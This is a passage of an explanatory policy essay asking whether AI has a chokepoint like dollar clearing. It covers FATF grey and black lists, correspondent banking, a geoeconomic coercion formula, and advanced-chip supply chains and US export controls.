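# Whether artificial intelligence has a chokepoint comparable to dollar clearing and correspondent banking

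## How exclusion from dollar payments enforces financial standards

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. It cannot fine countries or take them to court, but it publishes the names of those that fall short. Governments usually work to get off its lists, largely because foreign banks grow wary of a listed country and may stop handling its payments in US dollars. Nearly every economy needs dollar payments, and most of these payments pass through banks and systems under US law. Those banks and systems form a chokepoint, a point in a network that others must pass through and that a state can close to chosen parties.

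Some writers on AI governance want governments to enforce AI safety standards in the same way. Whether governments could penalize a country that ignores such standards, as countries on an FATF list are penalized, depends on whether AI has anything comparable to dollar payments, something that countries cannot do without and that a few states control. The plausible candidates are advanced chips, cloud computing, access to the strongest models, and entry to large consumer markets.

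AI chips, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs and Huawei's Ascend line, are processors built for training and running AI models. Compute is the computing power they supply. Cloud companies own data centres full of chips and rent out access to them over a network. Developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models, mostly keep them on their own servers and let customers send requests through an application programming interface (API). Other developers release open-weight models by publishing the trained parameters, or weights, so that anyone with suitable hardware can download and run the model.

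### One payment from Nairobi to Seoul

Kenya has been on the FATF's "grey list", the milder of its two lists, since February 2024. Suppose an importer in Nairobi owes $1 million to a machinery maker in Seoul, under a contract in dollars, and tells its bank to pay. The bank holds its dollars in an account at a larger bank in New York. This is correspondent banking, in which one bank holds an account with another to make payments in a currency or country it cannot reach itself. In the law review article *Financial Statecraft*, Steele, a former US Treasury official, describes such accounts as the way foreign banks get access to dollars and the US financial system.

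The Nairobi bank sends its instruction over SWIFT, a messaging network owned by a Belgium-based association of banks. SWIFT carries the instruction but not the money. The instruction is for the New York correspondent to take $1 million out of the Nairobi bank's account and pass it to the Seoul bank for the supplier. It includes the names of the payer, the payee and the banks on both sides.

If the Seoul bank keeps an account at the same New York bank, that bank only has to change two entries in its own ledger. Otherwise the money moves between two banks in the United States through one of two systems. CHIPS, a private system owned by large banks, offsets payments against one another during the day, so its members need less cash to settle them. Fedwire, which belongs to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, settles each payment separately and immediately. Either way, the Seoul bank's dollar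 balance rises by $1 million, and the bank credits its customer. This final settlement between banks is called dollar clearing.

The New York bank can refuse the payment before any of this happens. Its software compares the names in the message with the sanctions list of the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control. If a name matches, the bank must reject the payment or freeze the money. If the payment merely looks odd, staff may hold it, ask the Nairobi bank who the importer is, and report suspicious activity to the authorities. The New York bank can also decide that the Nairobi bank is not worth the trouble and close its account, which stops every dollar payment the Nairobi bank sends through that account. This is a commercial decision that no government has to order or approve.

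The Nairobi bank can then look for another correspondent or pay through a larger bank in Africa or Europe that still has an account in New York. Paying through a larger bank costs more and adds another set of checks. Switching to euros would be of limited help, since banks in Frankfurt and Paris work under the same FATF standards.

### What a listing changes

The G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries created the FATF in 1989. Its forty Recommendations, last revised in June 2026, are an international standard rather than a treaty. FATF (2012) says countries should implement them through measures adapted to their own circumstances. Governments write the standard into national law, and assessors from other countries then judge the result. The current round of evaluations began in late 2025, will last almost six years, and puts more weight than earlier rounds on whether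 the laws work in practice.

Two of the Recommendations apply directly to the payment from Nairobi. Recommendation 13, on correspondent banking, requires a bank to investigate a foreign bank before opening an account for it. The bank must find out about the foreign bank's business and reputation and how well its home authorities supervise it, assess its controls against money laundering, and get approval from senior management. A New York bank must therefore assess Kenya's regulators as well as the Kenyan bank. Recommendation 19, on higher-risk countries, requires banks to apply enhanced due diligence, meaning deeper and more frequent checks, to customers and banks from countries for which the FATF calls for it. Governments must also be able to impose countermeasures, either when the FATF calls for them or on their own initiative.

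Only the "black list" triggers Recommendation 19. The June 2026 edition of that list, the FATF's *High-Risk Jurisdictions subject to a Call for Action*, contains three countries. The FATF asks all states to end correspondent relationships with North Korean banks, close those banks' branches and limit other business. The measures it asks them to take against Iran include forbidding new correspondent relationships and reviewing existing ones. For Myanmar, it asks only for enhanced due diligence.

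The grey list is longer and formally much weaker. FATF's *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring* (2026) lists 22 jurisdictions for June, including Angola, Bolivia, Kuwait, Monaco and Vietnam. Each of these governments has agreed to an action plan with deadlines. Angola, for instance, has to show better supervision outside banking, quicker access to information on who really owns companies, and more investigations and prosecutions. In the statement accompanying its *grey list* (2026), the FATF does not ask for enhanced due diligence and says its standards "do not envisage derisking", the industry's term for cutting off whole classes of customers. Grey-listing therefore formally changes nothing for the $1 million.

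Banks pull back anyway because of how national regulators use the lists. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, passes the FATF's decisions on to American banks. Its notice on the February meeting, *Financial Action Task Force Identifies Jurisdictions with Anti-Money Laundering* (2026), told banks to consider the FATF's stance when reviewing their own policies and reminded them that US rules require a due diligence programme for foreign banks' correspondent accounts. It also told them not to use these duties as grounds for wholesale derisking. In Britain, HM Treasury's *Money Laundering Advisory Notice* (2026) likewise paired a change in the lists with a reminder that the law requires enhanced checks on high-risk countries.

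Banks know that regulators fine them for letting dirty money through and hardly ever for turning away a small foreign bank, so a compliance officer in New York has more reason to close a risky account than to keep it. Real banks do not calculate this precisely, but invented figures can illustrate the incentive. Suppose the Nairobi account earns the bank $300,000 a year in fees and the extra checks after a listing cost $100,000. The account still makes money. But if the officer puts the yearly chance of a billion-dollar penalty over this account at one in four thousand, the expected loss is $250,000, and the account is no longer worth keeping.

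The political scientist Julia Morse used the term "market enforcement" in 2019 for the way global banks enforce the FATF's standards while managing their own costs and legal risk. In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) estimated that grey-listing cuts banking and capital inflows by 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. Several earlier studies, mostly using annual data, had found little or no consistent effect. Lagarda and Verastegui attribute the drop to the compliance departments of correspondent banks, where a formal listing can trigger automatic routines that tighten credit lines and add screening, even though the country's failings were public well before the listing.

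Leaving the list takes years. The FATF first decides that a country has substantially completed its plan, then sends a team to check on the spot before removing it. Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco passed the first stage in June 2026. They came off the list on 30 October, which left 18 countries on it (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026, *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'*, Reuters). Congo had made its commitment four years earlier, Bulgaria three and Côte d'Ivoire two. By June, every deadline in Cameroon's and Haiti's plans had passed with work still to do, and the FATF only encouraged both countries to continue.

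The pressure also has side effects that the FATF does not want. *FATF Greylisting and Financial Inclusion*, a study by the London think tank RUSI drawing on interviews in Nigeria and several other countries, found that governments and banks rushing to get off the list tend to adopt very cautious practices. Compliance costs rise, banks pull back from customers who are hard to check, and people without identity papers lose access to accounts.

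### Coercion by the United States alone

FATF members decide together whether to list a country, judging it against a published standard. The United States can also act alone and for its own reasons, and two such cases explain much of the fear that makes banks so responsive to the lists.

Section 311 of the 2001 USA PATRIOT Act lets the Treasury Secretary declare a foreign bank or a whole country a "primary money laundering concern". The Treasury can then impose measures ranging from extra record-keeping to a ban on correspondent accounts in the United States. In September 2005 it declared Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau which it accused of helping North Korea to launder money, to be such a concern and proposed to ban the bank's correspondent accounts. Depositors rushed to withdraw their savings, the Macau authorities froze about $25 million in accounts linked to North Korea, and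 banks in other countries began to drop their North Korean customers. The announcement had caused this damage long before the ban became final in March 2007.

BNP Paribas, the largest bank in France, was punished for not pulling back. It moved billions of dollars through the United States for clients in Sudan, Iran and Cuba, all under US sanctions, and hid their names from its American correspondents. Much of this business broke no French law, but the payments cleared in New York, which gave American prosecutors jurisdiction. In June 2014 the bank pleaded guilty and agreed to pay almost $9 billion. New York's banking regulator also barred parts of the bank from clearing dollars through New York for a year, which may have frightened an international bank more than the fine.

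The FATF played no part in either case, and the two forms of pressure differ in purpose. They can overlap, however, as they do for Iran. The FATF asks states to keep Iranian banks from opening new correspondent accounts. A 2019 FinCEN rule under Section 311 goes further by forbidding American banks to hold accounts for Iranian banks and forbidding foreign banks to use their own American accounts on an Iranian bank's behalf. In its February notice, FinCEN acknowledges that US sanctions on Iran "go beyond the relevant FATF recommendations". The FATF sets the standard and lists the countries, but much of the deterrent comes from American law. Compliance officers would probably give the lists much less weight if no bank had ever been fined $9 billion.

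Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman set out the general theory of such power in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). Networks such as those for payments tend to grow around a few hubs, because each newcomer gains most by connecting where everyone else already is. A state with legal authority over a hub, and with agencies able to use that authority, can watch what passes through (the panopticon effect) and shut chosen parties out (the chokepoint effect). Steele recounts clear examples of both from finance. After September 2001, the US government obtained transaction data from SWIFT for the first time, to trace al-Qaeda's funding. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies restricted important Russian banks' access to SWIFT and froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves.

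The two effects work together because a state can exclude particular users from a hub only if it can see who uses it. Otherwise it must either leave the hub open or close it to everyone, and closing dollar clearing to everyone would ruin the United States.

### Six conditions for a strong chokepoint

Not every bottleneck gives a state this kind of power. Wood (2026), in *Chokepoints and the New Geography of Power*, a Wilson Center paper, keeps the word for concentrated points through which wider systems must move, and leaves out, for example, a general shortage of skilled workers, which may hold an economy back but which nobody can switch off. The financial case suggests a stricter test, with six conditions:

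- Concentrated control: one state, or a few that act together, must govern the hub, as US law governs Fedwire, CHIPS and the correspondent banks in New York.
- Poor substitutes: a country that loses access must have nowhere comparable to go, and a bank without a dollar correspondent finds that the banks offering euros or pounds apply the same standards.
- Continuous dependence: users must need the hub again every day, because last month's access to dollar clearing does nothing for this month's import bill.
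- Visibility of users: the controlling state must be able to tell who is using the hub, as it can when each payment message carries the names of payer and payee.
- Private firms that enforce: companies must do the checking and refusing themselves, at their own expense and out of fear for their own business, as banks have done since long before the BNP Paribas case.
- Access restored on compliance: a country that reforms must get back what it lost, since otherwise it has no reason to reform.

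Of these conditions, control and substitutes determine how much a cut-off hurts its target, a relation that economists have expressed as a formula. Continuous dependence determines how soon the harm begins and whether stockpiling can delay it. Visibility and private enforcement make it possible to target the cut-off and maintain it for years without many inspectors. The last condition separates enforcing a standard from merely punishing. Without it, a chokepoint could still hurt an adversary, and might be useful for that, but it would give a government little reason to adopt AI safety rules set by others.

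Dollar clearing itself does not fully meet the last condition. Lagarda and Verastegui found that after a country leaves the grey list, its financial flows recover only 40 to 70 percent of the loss, probably because a correspondent relationship costs more to rebuild than to end. Even after the FATF withdraws its warning, it cannot make a bank in New York reopen an account. The six conditions also come from one successful case, so some may be specific to finance and unnecessary for a chokepoint in AI.

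### Where the financial lever is weak

Large economies face less risk from the grey list. None of the 22 countries on it in June 2026 has a seat of its own in the G20, the group of major economies, although two G20 members, Turkey and South Africa, have been on the list in recent years. The FATF decides by consensus among its members, which include China, and it has been cautious with powerful countries. It suspended Russia's membership in February 2023 but has not put the country on either list. The United States and its allies imposed their measures against Russia outside the FATF. Size also affects how much damage listing does. Lagarda and Verastegui found that the fall in inflows was concentrated in emerging and developing economies.

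A large target can also retaliate. When the United States imposed sweeping tariffs in April 2025, Steele notes, European proposals for retaliation included taxing American banks and excluding them from public contracts. Farrell, in *The Weaponized World Economy*, an essay for *Foreign Affairs*, argues that Washington has to defend itself in a world where other powers have their own chokepoints. The obvious example is China's hold on the processing of rare earths, a group of metals that much advanced manufacturing needs.

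States that are already outside the dollar system have little left to lose from further exclusion. The FATF has pressed for countermeasures against North Korea for more than a decade, but in June 2026 it reported that the country had increased its connections with the international financial system, usually disguising them through front companies, shell companies and joint ventures. It added that the end of the United Nations panel of experts on the North Korea sanctions has made reliable information harder to get.

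Iran is a less clear-cut case. It agreed to an action plan in 2016 but let it expire in January 2018 with most of it undone, and the FATF has called for full countermeasures against it since February 2020. But Iran has ratified two UN conventions that the plan required, on organised crime and on terrorist financing, though with reservations that the FATF considers too broad. In September 2026 it also reported a new procedure for foreign requests to freeze assets. *International cooperation* (2026), a summary of the October meeting by Finland's financial regulator, FIN-FSA, records this as limited progress. Iran may have failed to comply fully partly because it would gain so little. American sanctions would still keep its banks out of New York even if the FATF lifted its countermeasures.

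China has built the most substantial alternative, the Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), which began operating in 2015 and settles payments in renminbi. It suits trade with China, where exporters can spend the renminbi they earn, but does much less for an importer in Nairobi whose supplier wants dollars. As of June 2026, Wood judges that CIPS and other attempts to escape Western-controlled systems still face substantial limits because the dollar has deep markets, trusted courts and no fully comparable rival. Most of the Chinese banks that use CIPS also want to keep their dollar business, which leaves them exposed to US threats of secondary sanctions, which are penalties on third parties that deal with a sanctioned country. After the US government made such a threat over Russia's military industry in December 2023, several large Chinese banks reportedly delayed or refused payments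 from Russia during 2024, including payments in renminbi.

Stablecoins, digital tokens that a company issues and promises to redeem at a fixed value, nearly always one dollar, bypass correspondent banks. A holder can send them within minutes to anyone with a crypto wallet. Their use in crime is no longer marginal. GCFFC's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), which reports the findings of an October summit of public authorities, banks and campaigners, lists stablecoins among the channels through which criminals move value faster than regulation can keep up. Regulators are catching up in places. The FATF's countermeasures against Iran now cover firms that deal in virtual assets as well as banks. In the United States, the GENIUS Act of July 2025 places stablecoin issuers under the same anti-laundering law as banks and requires them to be able to freeze tokens on a lawful order.

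A payment in a dollar stablecoin relies on an issuer instead of a New York correspondent, and that issuer is often within reach of US law. The switch may be worthwhile for a smuggler moving a few million dollars, but covering a country's whole import bill this way looks much harder. The machinery maker in Seoul pays its workers in won, and to turn tokens into won it needs an exchange and then a bank, both of which apply the FATF's checks.

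## How much of an input must be controlled before a cut-off hurts

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) gives a formula for the harm a cut-off does, which combines how concentrated control of an input is with how poor its substitutes are. The paper also uses trade data to estimate how much pressure the United States and China can put on other countries. It has no estimates for AI chips or models, but the formula shows what one would need to know about an AI input to judge whether losing it would hurt as much as losing access to dollars.

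### When a target gives in

In the model, a dominant state controls inputs that foreign firms want to buy. It offers each firm a choice between doing as it asks and losing those inputs. Because the state has no legal authority over the firms, it can get only what they would rather give up than lose access. The economists write this limit as

V − T ≥ V°

V is the firm's profit if it keeps all its inputs and changes its business as the state demands. T is any payment it makes to the state. V° is its profit if it refuses and has only the inputs it can still buy. The firm complies as long as the left side is at least as large as the right.

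Suppose a firm earns $100 million a year with all its inputs and $70 million without the ones a state controls. The state can make the firm accept payments or changes that cost it up to $30 million a year. Clayton and colleagues measure the state's power over a target by this gap, as a proportion of profits.

The target can also be a government. If asked to adopt burdensome AI safety rules, it would weigh that burden against the loss of the chips, cloud services or models that others might withhold. Iran's half-finished FATF plan fits the inequality. American sanctions stay in place whether or not Iran completes the plan, so V is hardly larger than V°, and even a modest demand may be too burdensome to accept.

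*The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (2026), by the same three economists, compares coercing firms with coercing governments. To keep advanced chipmaking tools out of China, for example, the United States could press either the Dutch manufacturer ASML or the Dutch government. A firm is often easier to coerce because it considers its own losses but not how its choice affects other firms. A government takes the whole economy into account, but it can change the behaviour of firms that the dominant state has no hold over. The FATF's lists put pressure on both, since the FATF makes its demands of governments while a listed country's banks are harmed first.

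### From market share to cost

How far profits fall after a cut-off depends on how much more expensive the firm's inputs become. The controlled share, ω, is the fraction of a country's foreign supply of an input that one state or coalition can withhold. The elasticity of substitution, σ, says how easily buyers can replace one foreign supplier's product with another's, and a low value means that replacement is hard. After a cut-off, the cost of the country's foreign supply is multiplied by

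(1 / (1 − ω))^(1 / (σ − 1))

The formula applies when σ is above 1 and ω is below 1. In this calculation, the cost goes up even though no supplier raises its price, because the remaining suppliers' products are imperfect replacements and a buyer needs more of them to get the same benefit.

For finance, Clayton and colleagues set σ at 1.78, based on earlier estimates of 1.6 for financial services and 2.2 for insurance. If a coalition controls 90 percent of a country's foreign finance, 1 / (1 − ω) is 10 and the exponent is 1 / 0.78, or about 1.28. Foreign finance therefore becomes 10^1.28, or about 19, times as expensive. For goods and all other services, they use a σ of 6, a common choice in trade research, and 90 percent control raises the cost by only about 60 percent.

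| Controlled share (ω) | Cost of foreign finance (σ = 1.78) | Cost of foreign goods and other services (σ = 6) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.4 times | 1.1 times |
| 0.80 | 7.9 times | 1.4 times |
| 0.90 | 19 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.95 | 47 times | 1.8 times |
| 0.99 | 370 times | 2.5 times |

A small outside supplier therefore makes a great difference. When its share of the foreign supply of finance grows from 1 to 10 percent, the multiple falls from about 370 to 19, and at 20 percent it is about 8. Ease of substitution matters just as much. Controlling 99 percent of an ordinary good has about the same effect on its cost as controlling half of finance.

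These multiples overstate the damage to a whole economy, because most countries spend little on foreign finance. The full measure of power also takes in how much of its spending a country puts into the input and how far domestic suppliers can fill the gap. In *Geoeconomic Pressure* (2026), a set of slides, Maggiori gives a simplified version that leaves out domestic suppliers:

Power ∝ Ω × 1 / (σ − 1) × (−log(1 − ω))

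The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and Ω is the share of the country's spending that goes to the input. An input that takes up very little spending gives little power unless it is very hard to replace or one coalition controls almost all of it.

In 2019 the average country put 5 percent of its spending into finance and bought 17 percent of that abroad. With these figures, the full measure gives a fall in profits of about 26 log points if the coalition controls 99 percent of the foreign supply, 11.5 at 90 percent and 7.7 at 80 percent. (Log points are close to percentages when the numbers are small.) Reducing control from 99 to 90 percent therefore removes more than half of the coalition's power, and reducing it to 80 percent removes a third of what is left.

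*Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), the three economists' article for the International Monetary Fund's magazine, makes the stronger claim that a rival with a 10 percent share is enough for a medium-sized economy to withstand much of a dominant power's coercion. The full measure supports a milder claim, since a loss of 11.5 log points is still serious. That loss is in profits, however, and under the paper's assumptions the loss of national income is only about a fifth as large.

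### American and Chinese power in 2019

Clayton and colleagues applied the measure to trade and production data for 2019, the last year before the pandemic. They looked at what the United States could withhold alone, and then with a coalition of the euro area, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Switzerland, Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Bulgaria, Croatia and the Czech Republic. The Chinese coalition consisted of China, Russia, Belarus, Syria and Iran.

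The American coalition supplied more than 80 or 90 percent of many countries' foreign finance. The simple average across countries was 78 percent for the coalition and 22 percent for the United States alone. Losing American finance alone would cut the average country's profits by about 1 log point, compared with about 7 for losing the whole coalition's. The dollar's reach may make the United States look less dependent on its allies than it is, since even SWIFT is a Belgian cooperative. The estimates would rise considerably if Singapore, a financial centre outside the coalition, joined a cut-off.

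Finance accounts for about two-fifths of the coalition's power over the average country, far more than its small share of spending would suggest. Goods and other services still make up the larger part for most countries. China's power comes almost entirely from manufacturing. Vietnam would lose 6.8 log points if China cut it off, and finance would account for less than 0.1 of them.

Large countries are less vulnerable, much as they are with the grey list. The American coalition could inflict losses of almost 26 log points on Mexico and 37 on the United Arab Emirates, but only about 5 on India and about 4 on China. Finance accounts for 0.6 log points of China's loss. Large countries make more of what they need at home, so control over a given share of their imports does less harm.

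Russia is the paper's example of a country that prepared for a cut-off. After it seized Crimea in 2014 and came under Western sanctions, it built its own payment messaging system and developed links with China. Clayton and colleagues estimate that the coalition's share of Russia's foreign finance fell from about 93 to 84 percent. They also estimate that the coalition's financial power over Russia roughly halved, partly because Russia was spending less on foreign finance overall. In the magazine article they suggest that this helps to explain why the financial sanctions of 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. The evidence is thin, because much of the data on Russia's purchases is estimated and another dataset shows the coalition's share hardly changing. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge in the paper's appendix that the evidence is not conclusive.

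### Why rivals to a large network start weak

In the model, σ and ω depend partly on how an industry works. Payment hubs attract newcomers through a network effect, in which a product becomes more valuable to each user as others adopt it. A network with 100 members is worth far more to a newcomer than one with 5, even if both run on identical software. In the simplest version of the paper's model, the dominant state's financial service improves with use worldwide, while a home-grown service improves only with use at home. Each country gains by joining the larger system, and its own alternative stays small and low in quality.

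The dominant state can also make the rival worse. The 2026 paper on targets uses the example of American pressure on European firms to give up telecommunications equipment from the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. Each firm considers only its own costs when it drops the equipment, but its decision makes the equipment a little less attractive to the others. The remaining firms then have less reason to refuse, so the United States can demand more of them.

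Economies of scale have a similar effect, because a small rival cannot spread its costs over as many customers. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, describe strategic inputs as widely used, valuable to their buyers and hard to replace. Some inputs, such as oil and rare earths, have these properties for physical reasons, and others have them because large-scale production or use drives out alternatives.

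AI has economies of scale. A leading chip factory costs billions of dollars before it sells anything, and developing a frontier model can also cost billions. The magazine article names AI alongside payment systems as a sector in which such forces are likely to matter more. Network effects are harder to find. A company in Nairobi does not get better answers from a model when a company in Seoul also uses it. A popular model does benefit its users indirectly, by attracting more compatible tools and earning more money for developing its successor, but these benefits are weaker than the benefit a bank gets from being able to pay almost any other bank.

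The best candidate for a real network effect is CUDA, the software platform for general computing on Nvidia's chips. Many developers write for it, so it has plenty of ready-made code and experienced users, and both attract more developers. Because CUDA is built for Nvidia's own chips, a buyer who switches to another maker may have to rewrite and retest software and retrain staff. This makes the other maker's chip a poorer substitute even if it calculates just as fast.

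CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, probably has a looser hold on AI developers than a payment network has on banks. A bank cannot use a new network to pay banks that have not joined it, whereas an AI developer with enough skilled engineers can move its own software without waiting for anyone else. An issue brief by ICLE, a law and economics think tank, describes how the Chinese developer DeepSeek programmed part of each Nvidia H800 chip at a level below CUDA to get around the chip's limited speed in exchanging data with other chips. This showed that DeepSeek's engineers could do without some of CUDA's conveniences, but they were still using Nvidia's hardware, and doing without Nvidia is harder.

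### What is missing for AI

There seems to be no published estimate of σ for AI chips or frontier models. The closest figures Clayton and colleagues use are 6.4 and 8.1, from two studies, for computers, electronics and optical equipment. With values that high, even near-total control would do only moderate harm. But the category includes cameras and televisions as well as AI chips, and an average over such different products is weak evidence about any one of them. Clayton and colleagues found no estimate for information technology services and used their default value of 6.

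For models, the closest thing to a measurement comes from *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many models through one API. Across models, a 10 percent lower price was associated with only 0.5 to 0.7 percent more use. This may be because customers are reluctant to leave a model they trust, but more expensive models also tend to be better, which hides some of the effect of price. The comparison also cannot show what customers would do if their preferred model disappeared, which is what σ has to capture.

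The loss from a cut-off depends heavily on the missing number, which is how easily AI computing power can be replaced. Suppose a country puts 1 percent of its spending into AI computing power and buys 90 percent of it abroad, and a coalition controls 90 percent of that foreign supply. The full measure gives a loss of about 11 log points of profits if AI computing power is as hard to replace as finance, but only about 1.6 log points if it is as easy to replace as ordinary goods. So controlling 90 percent of the foreign supply could give the coalition a strong chokepoint or a rather weak one.

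The estimates also apply only to the medium run, when firms have time to rearrange their purchases but nobody has time to build a new industry. The harm could be much greater in the first weeks after a cut-off, at least for an input that users need every day. The harm from a chip embargo would begin more slowly, because owners can keep using the chips they already have for years.

Targets adapt over time. *Geoeconomic Pressure*, the study behind Maggiori's slides, used language models to extract firms' responses to trade restrictions from company documents. Firms affected by tariffs mainly changed their prices, while those affected by export controls were especially likely to invest in research and development, as Chinese firms did in response to American semiconductor controls. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that advances in algorithms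 have already undermined the assumption that chips are a permanent chokepoint. If so, the formula's result for a given year would overstate how long the power lasts.

Another assumption, that prices stay fixed, has the opposite effect. It means a country that loses its main supplier can buy as much as it likes from the others at the old price. This is reasonable when a coalition cuts off one small country. If the coalition cut off a large economy, or several countries at once, buyers would compete for whatever the outside suppliers could produce, and prices would rise. A maker with 10 percent of the market and no spare capacity would then offer much less protection than the formula implies. Open-weight AI models are different because downloading a copy doesn't reduce the supply for anyone else, although running them still takes chips.

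### How a promise of restraint can add to power

The paper's most surprising result is that a dominant state can lose out when nothing limits its demands, because other governments can see the threat coming and prepare for it. Suppose using the dominant state's payment system is worth 100 to a country, and a system of its own would be worth 60. The dominant state will demand the whole difference of 40, leaving the country with no more than it could have had alone. And while the country's banks were using the foreign system, its own would have stayed small and might no longer be worth even 60. The country therefore does best to keep the foreign system out from the start and build its own, which leaves the dominant state with nothing.

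Now suppose the dominant state can bind itself never to take more than a tenth of what the country gets from the system. The country joins and keeps 90, and the state collects 10. Both are better off than without the promise. A promise to take no more than half would fail because it would leave the country with 50, which is less than its own system is worth.

Countries separate completely only in the simplest version of the model. In the general version, they only tend to move away from the dominant state's inputs. But when one country leaves a network, it becomes less useful to the rest, which gives them more reason to leave. Clayton and colleagues call this a "fragmentation doom loop". They see bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization as ways for powerful states to make their restraint believable. They also argue that the United States and China have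 recently used economic threats far more freely, and that many countries are reducing their dependence in response.

Restraint of this kind may explain some of the FATF's success. The FATF publishes its standard and the steps for getting off its lists, so a government can work out what it would have to do to comply and what it would gain. The Treasury's powers under Section 311 offer much less assurance. A club of states could offer similar assurance about AI by setting out its conditions for access to chips or models in advance.

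Such a promise would have to be credible, and the paper says little about how to make it so. It assumes that the dominant state can commit itself, but real governments change and can leave the organizations they join. The model also has only one dominant state, so it does not show how much restraint that state would need if a second power, such as China, offered the same input with fewer conditions.

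## Advanced chips and the supply chain behind them

A small group of states already has more control over advanced chips than over any other candidate. Making an AI chip takes four steps that only a few companies can carry out at the highest level: designing the processor, manufacturing it, producing the fast memory that sits beside it, and building the machines that print its circuits. Nearly all of these companies are headquartered in the United States or in countries that work closely with it. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research firm Rhodium Group, rates the G7 countries and their partners as dominant in semiconductors but level with China in AI models.

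### Who controls each step

Nvidia, an American company, designs the most widely used AI chips but owns no chip factories. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that Nvidia will produce 5.9 million AI chips in 2026 and assumes that these will use 52 percent of the world's high-bandwidth memory. Nearly every leading AI chip needs this memory, so the figure is a rough guide to Nvidia's share of the market. Much of the rest goes to other American designers, such as AMD and Google. A buyer that Nvidia turned away could go to one of them, but if the US government cut the buyer off, all the American designers would have to refuse to sell to it.

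The Taiwanese company TSMC makes Nvidia's chips and, by the usual estimates, about nine-tenths of the world's most advanced processors. Taiwan's government has direct authority over the company, though its Arizona plant is subject to US law. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, fits about 113 million transistors onto a square millimetre with its best process in mass production, compared with about 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

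High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips placed next to the processor so that data reaches it quickly. Without enough HBM, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of the world's supply. Chinese HBM is about two generations behind.

Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon. ASML, in the Netherlands, is the only company that sells the extreme ultraviolet machines needed for the densest chips, and the Dutch government has never let it deliver one to China. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC has to use older machines that need several passes to print a fine pattern, which slows production and raises costs. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese companies to have advanced machines of their own until after 2030. Chip factories also need equipment for etching, depositing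 and inspecting thin layers of material. Most of that equipment comes from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan.

A few companies control the chain, but several governments have authority over them. The United States can give orders to Nvidia and Applied Materials but not to the governments of Taiwan, South Korea or the Netherlands, and has instead written export rules that claim authority over factories abroad.

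### How US law reaches foreign factories

An export control is a rule requiring a government licence before listed goods, software or technology may go to certain countries, firms or uses. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces these rules. Its Foreign Direct Product Rule extends them to goods made in other countries. The rule covers a foreign-made chip above certain performance limits if the chip, the factory that made it or that factory's main equipment is the direct product of listed US technology or software. Every advanced chip factory outside China relies on American machines and software, so the rule covers practically every advanced AI chip they make.

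Suppose a firm in Shanghai sends TSMC the design for an AI chip. TSMC could make the chip in Taiwan, ship it directly to China and take payment in Taiwanese currency. Neither the chip nor the money would pass through the United States, but TSMC would still need a licence from BIS because it used American machines to make the chip. BIS used this power in October 2023 against two Chinese designers of AI chips and their subsidiaries, 13 entities in all. *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, explains that any manufacturer making chips for these companies now needs a BIS licence before it can deliver.

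TSMC complies because it could not run its factories for long without American suppliers. If a manufacturer ignored the rule, Washington could cut off its supply of new machines, design software and spare parts. When the United States extended the rule to chips for Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders. *Why America Wins*, an essay by the AI forecasters at AI Futures Project, argues more broadly that TSMC's dependence on equipment from America and its allies puts it within the American sphere of influence.

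The rule reaches further on paper than American power over dollar payments, but gives Washington less control in practice. BNP Paribas fell under US jurisdiction because its clients' payments cleared in New York, whereas a chip can do so because of how a foreign factory made it. A New York bank handling a payment reads the names on it and can stop it. A chip can leave a factory in Taiwan for a buyer elsewhere in Asia with no American present, so BIS depends on foreign companies to apply for licences and to know who their customers really are. Those companies do not always know who they are supplying. A teardown cited by Epoch AI found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea in the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip in 2025.

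The rule also works only while factories need American technology. A plant using only Chinese equipment would be outside it, however good its chips were. Changing technology gives a bank no comparable way out of dollar clearing.

### Controls from 2022 to 2025

BIS introduced its first broad controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment for China in October 2022. The chip controls applied to chips that were fast at both calculating and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded by slowing the data exchange on its H100 and selling the result in China as the H800, the chip that DeepSeek later programmed below the level of CUDA. In October 2023, BIS removed the limit on data exchange from its test, which brought the H800 under control. It also required licences for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Later rule changes left some doubt about this requirement,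 but BIS said in guidance in May 2026 that it still applied, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports. Sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore need a licence, just as sales to its parent do.

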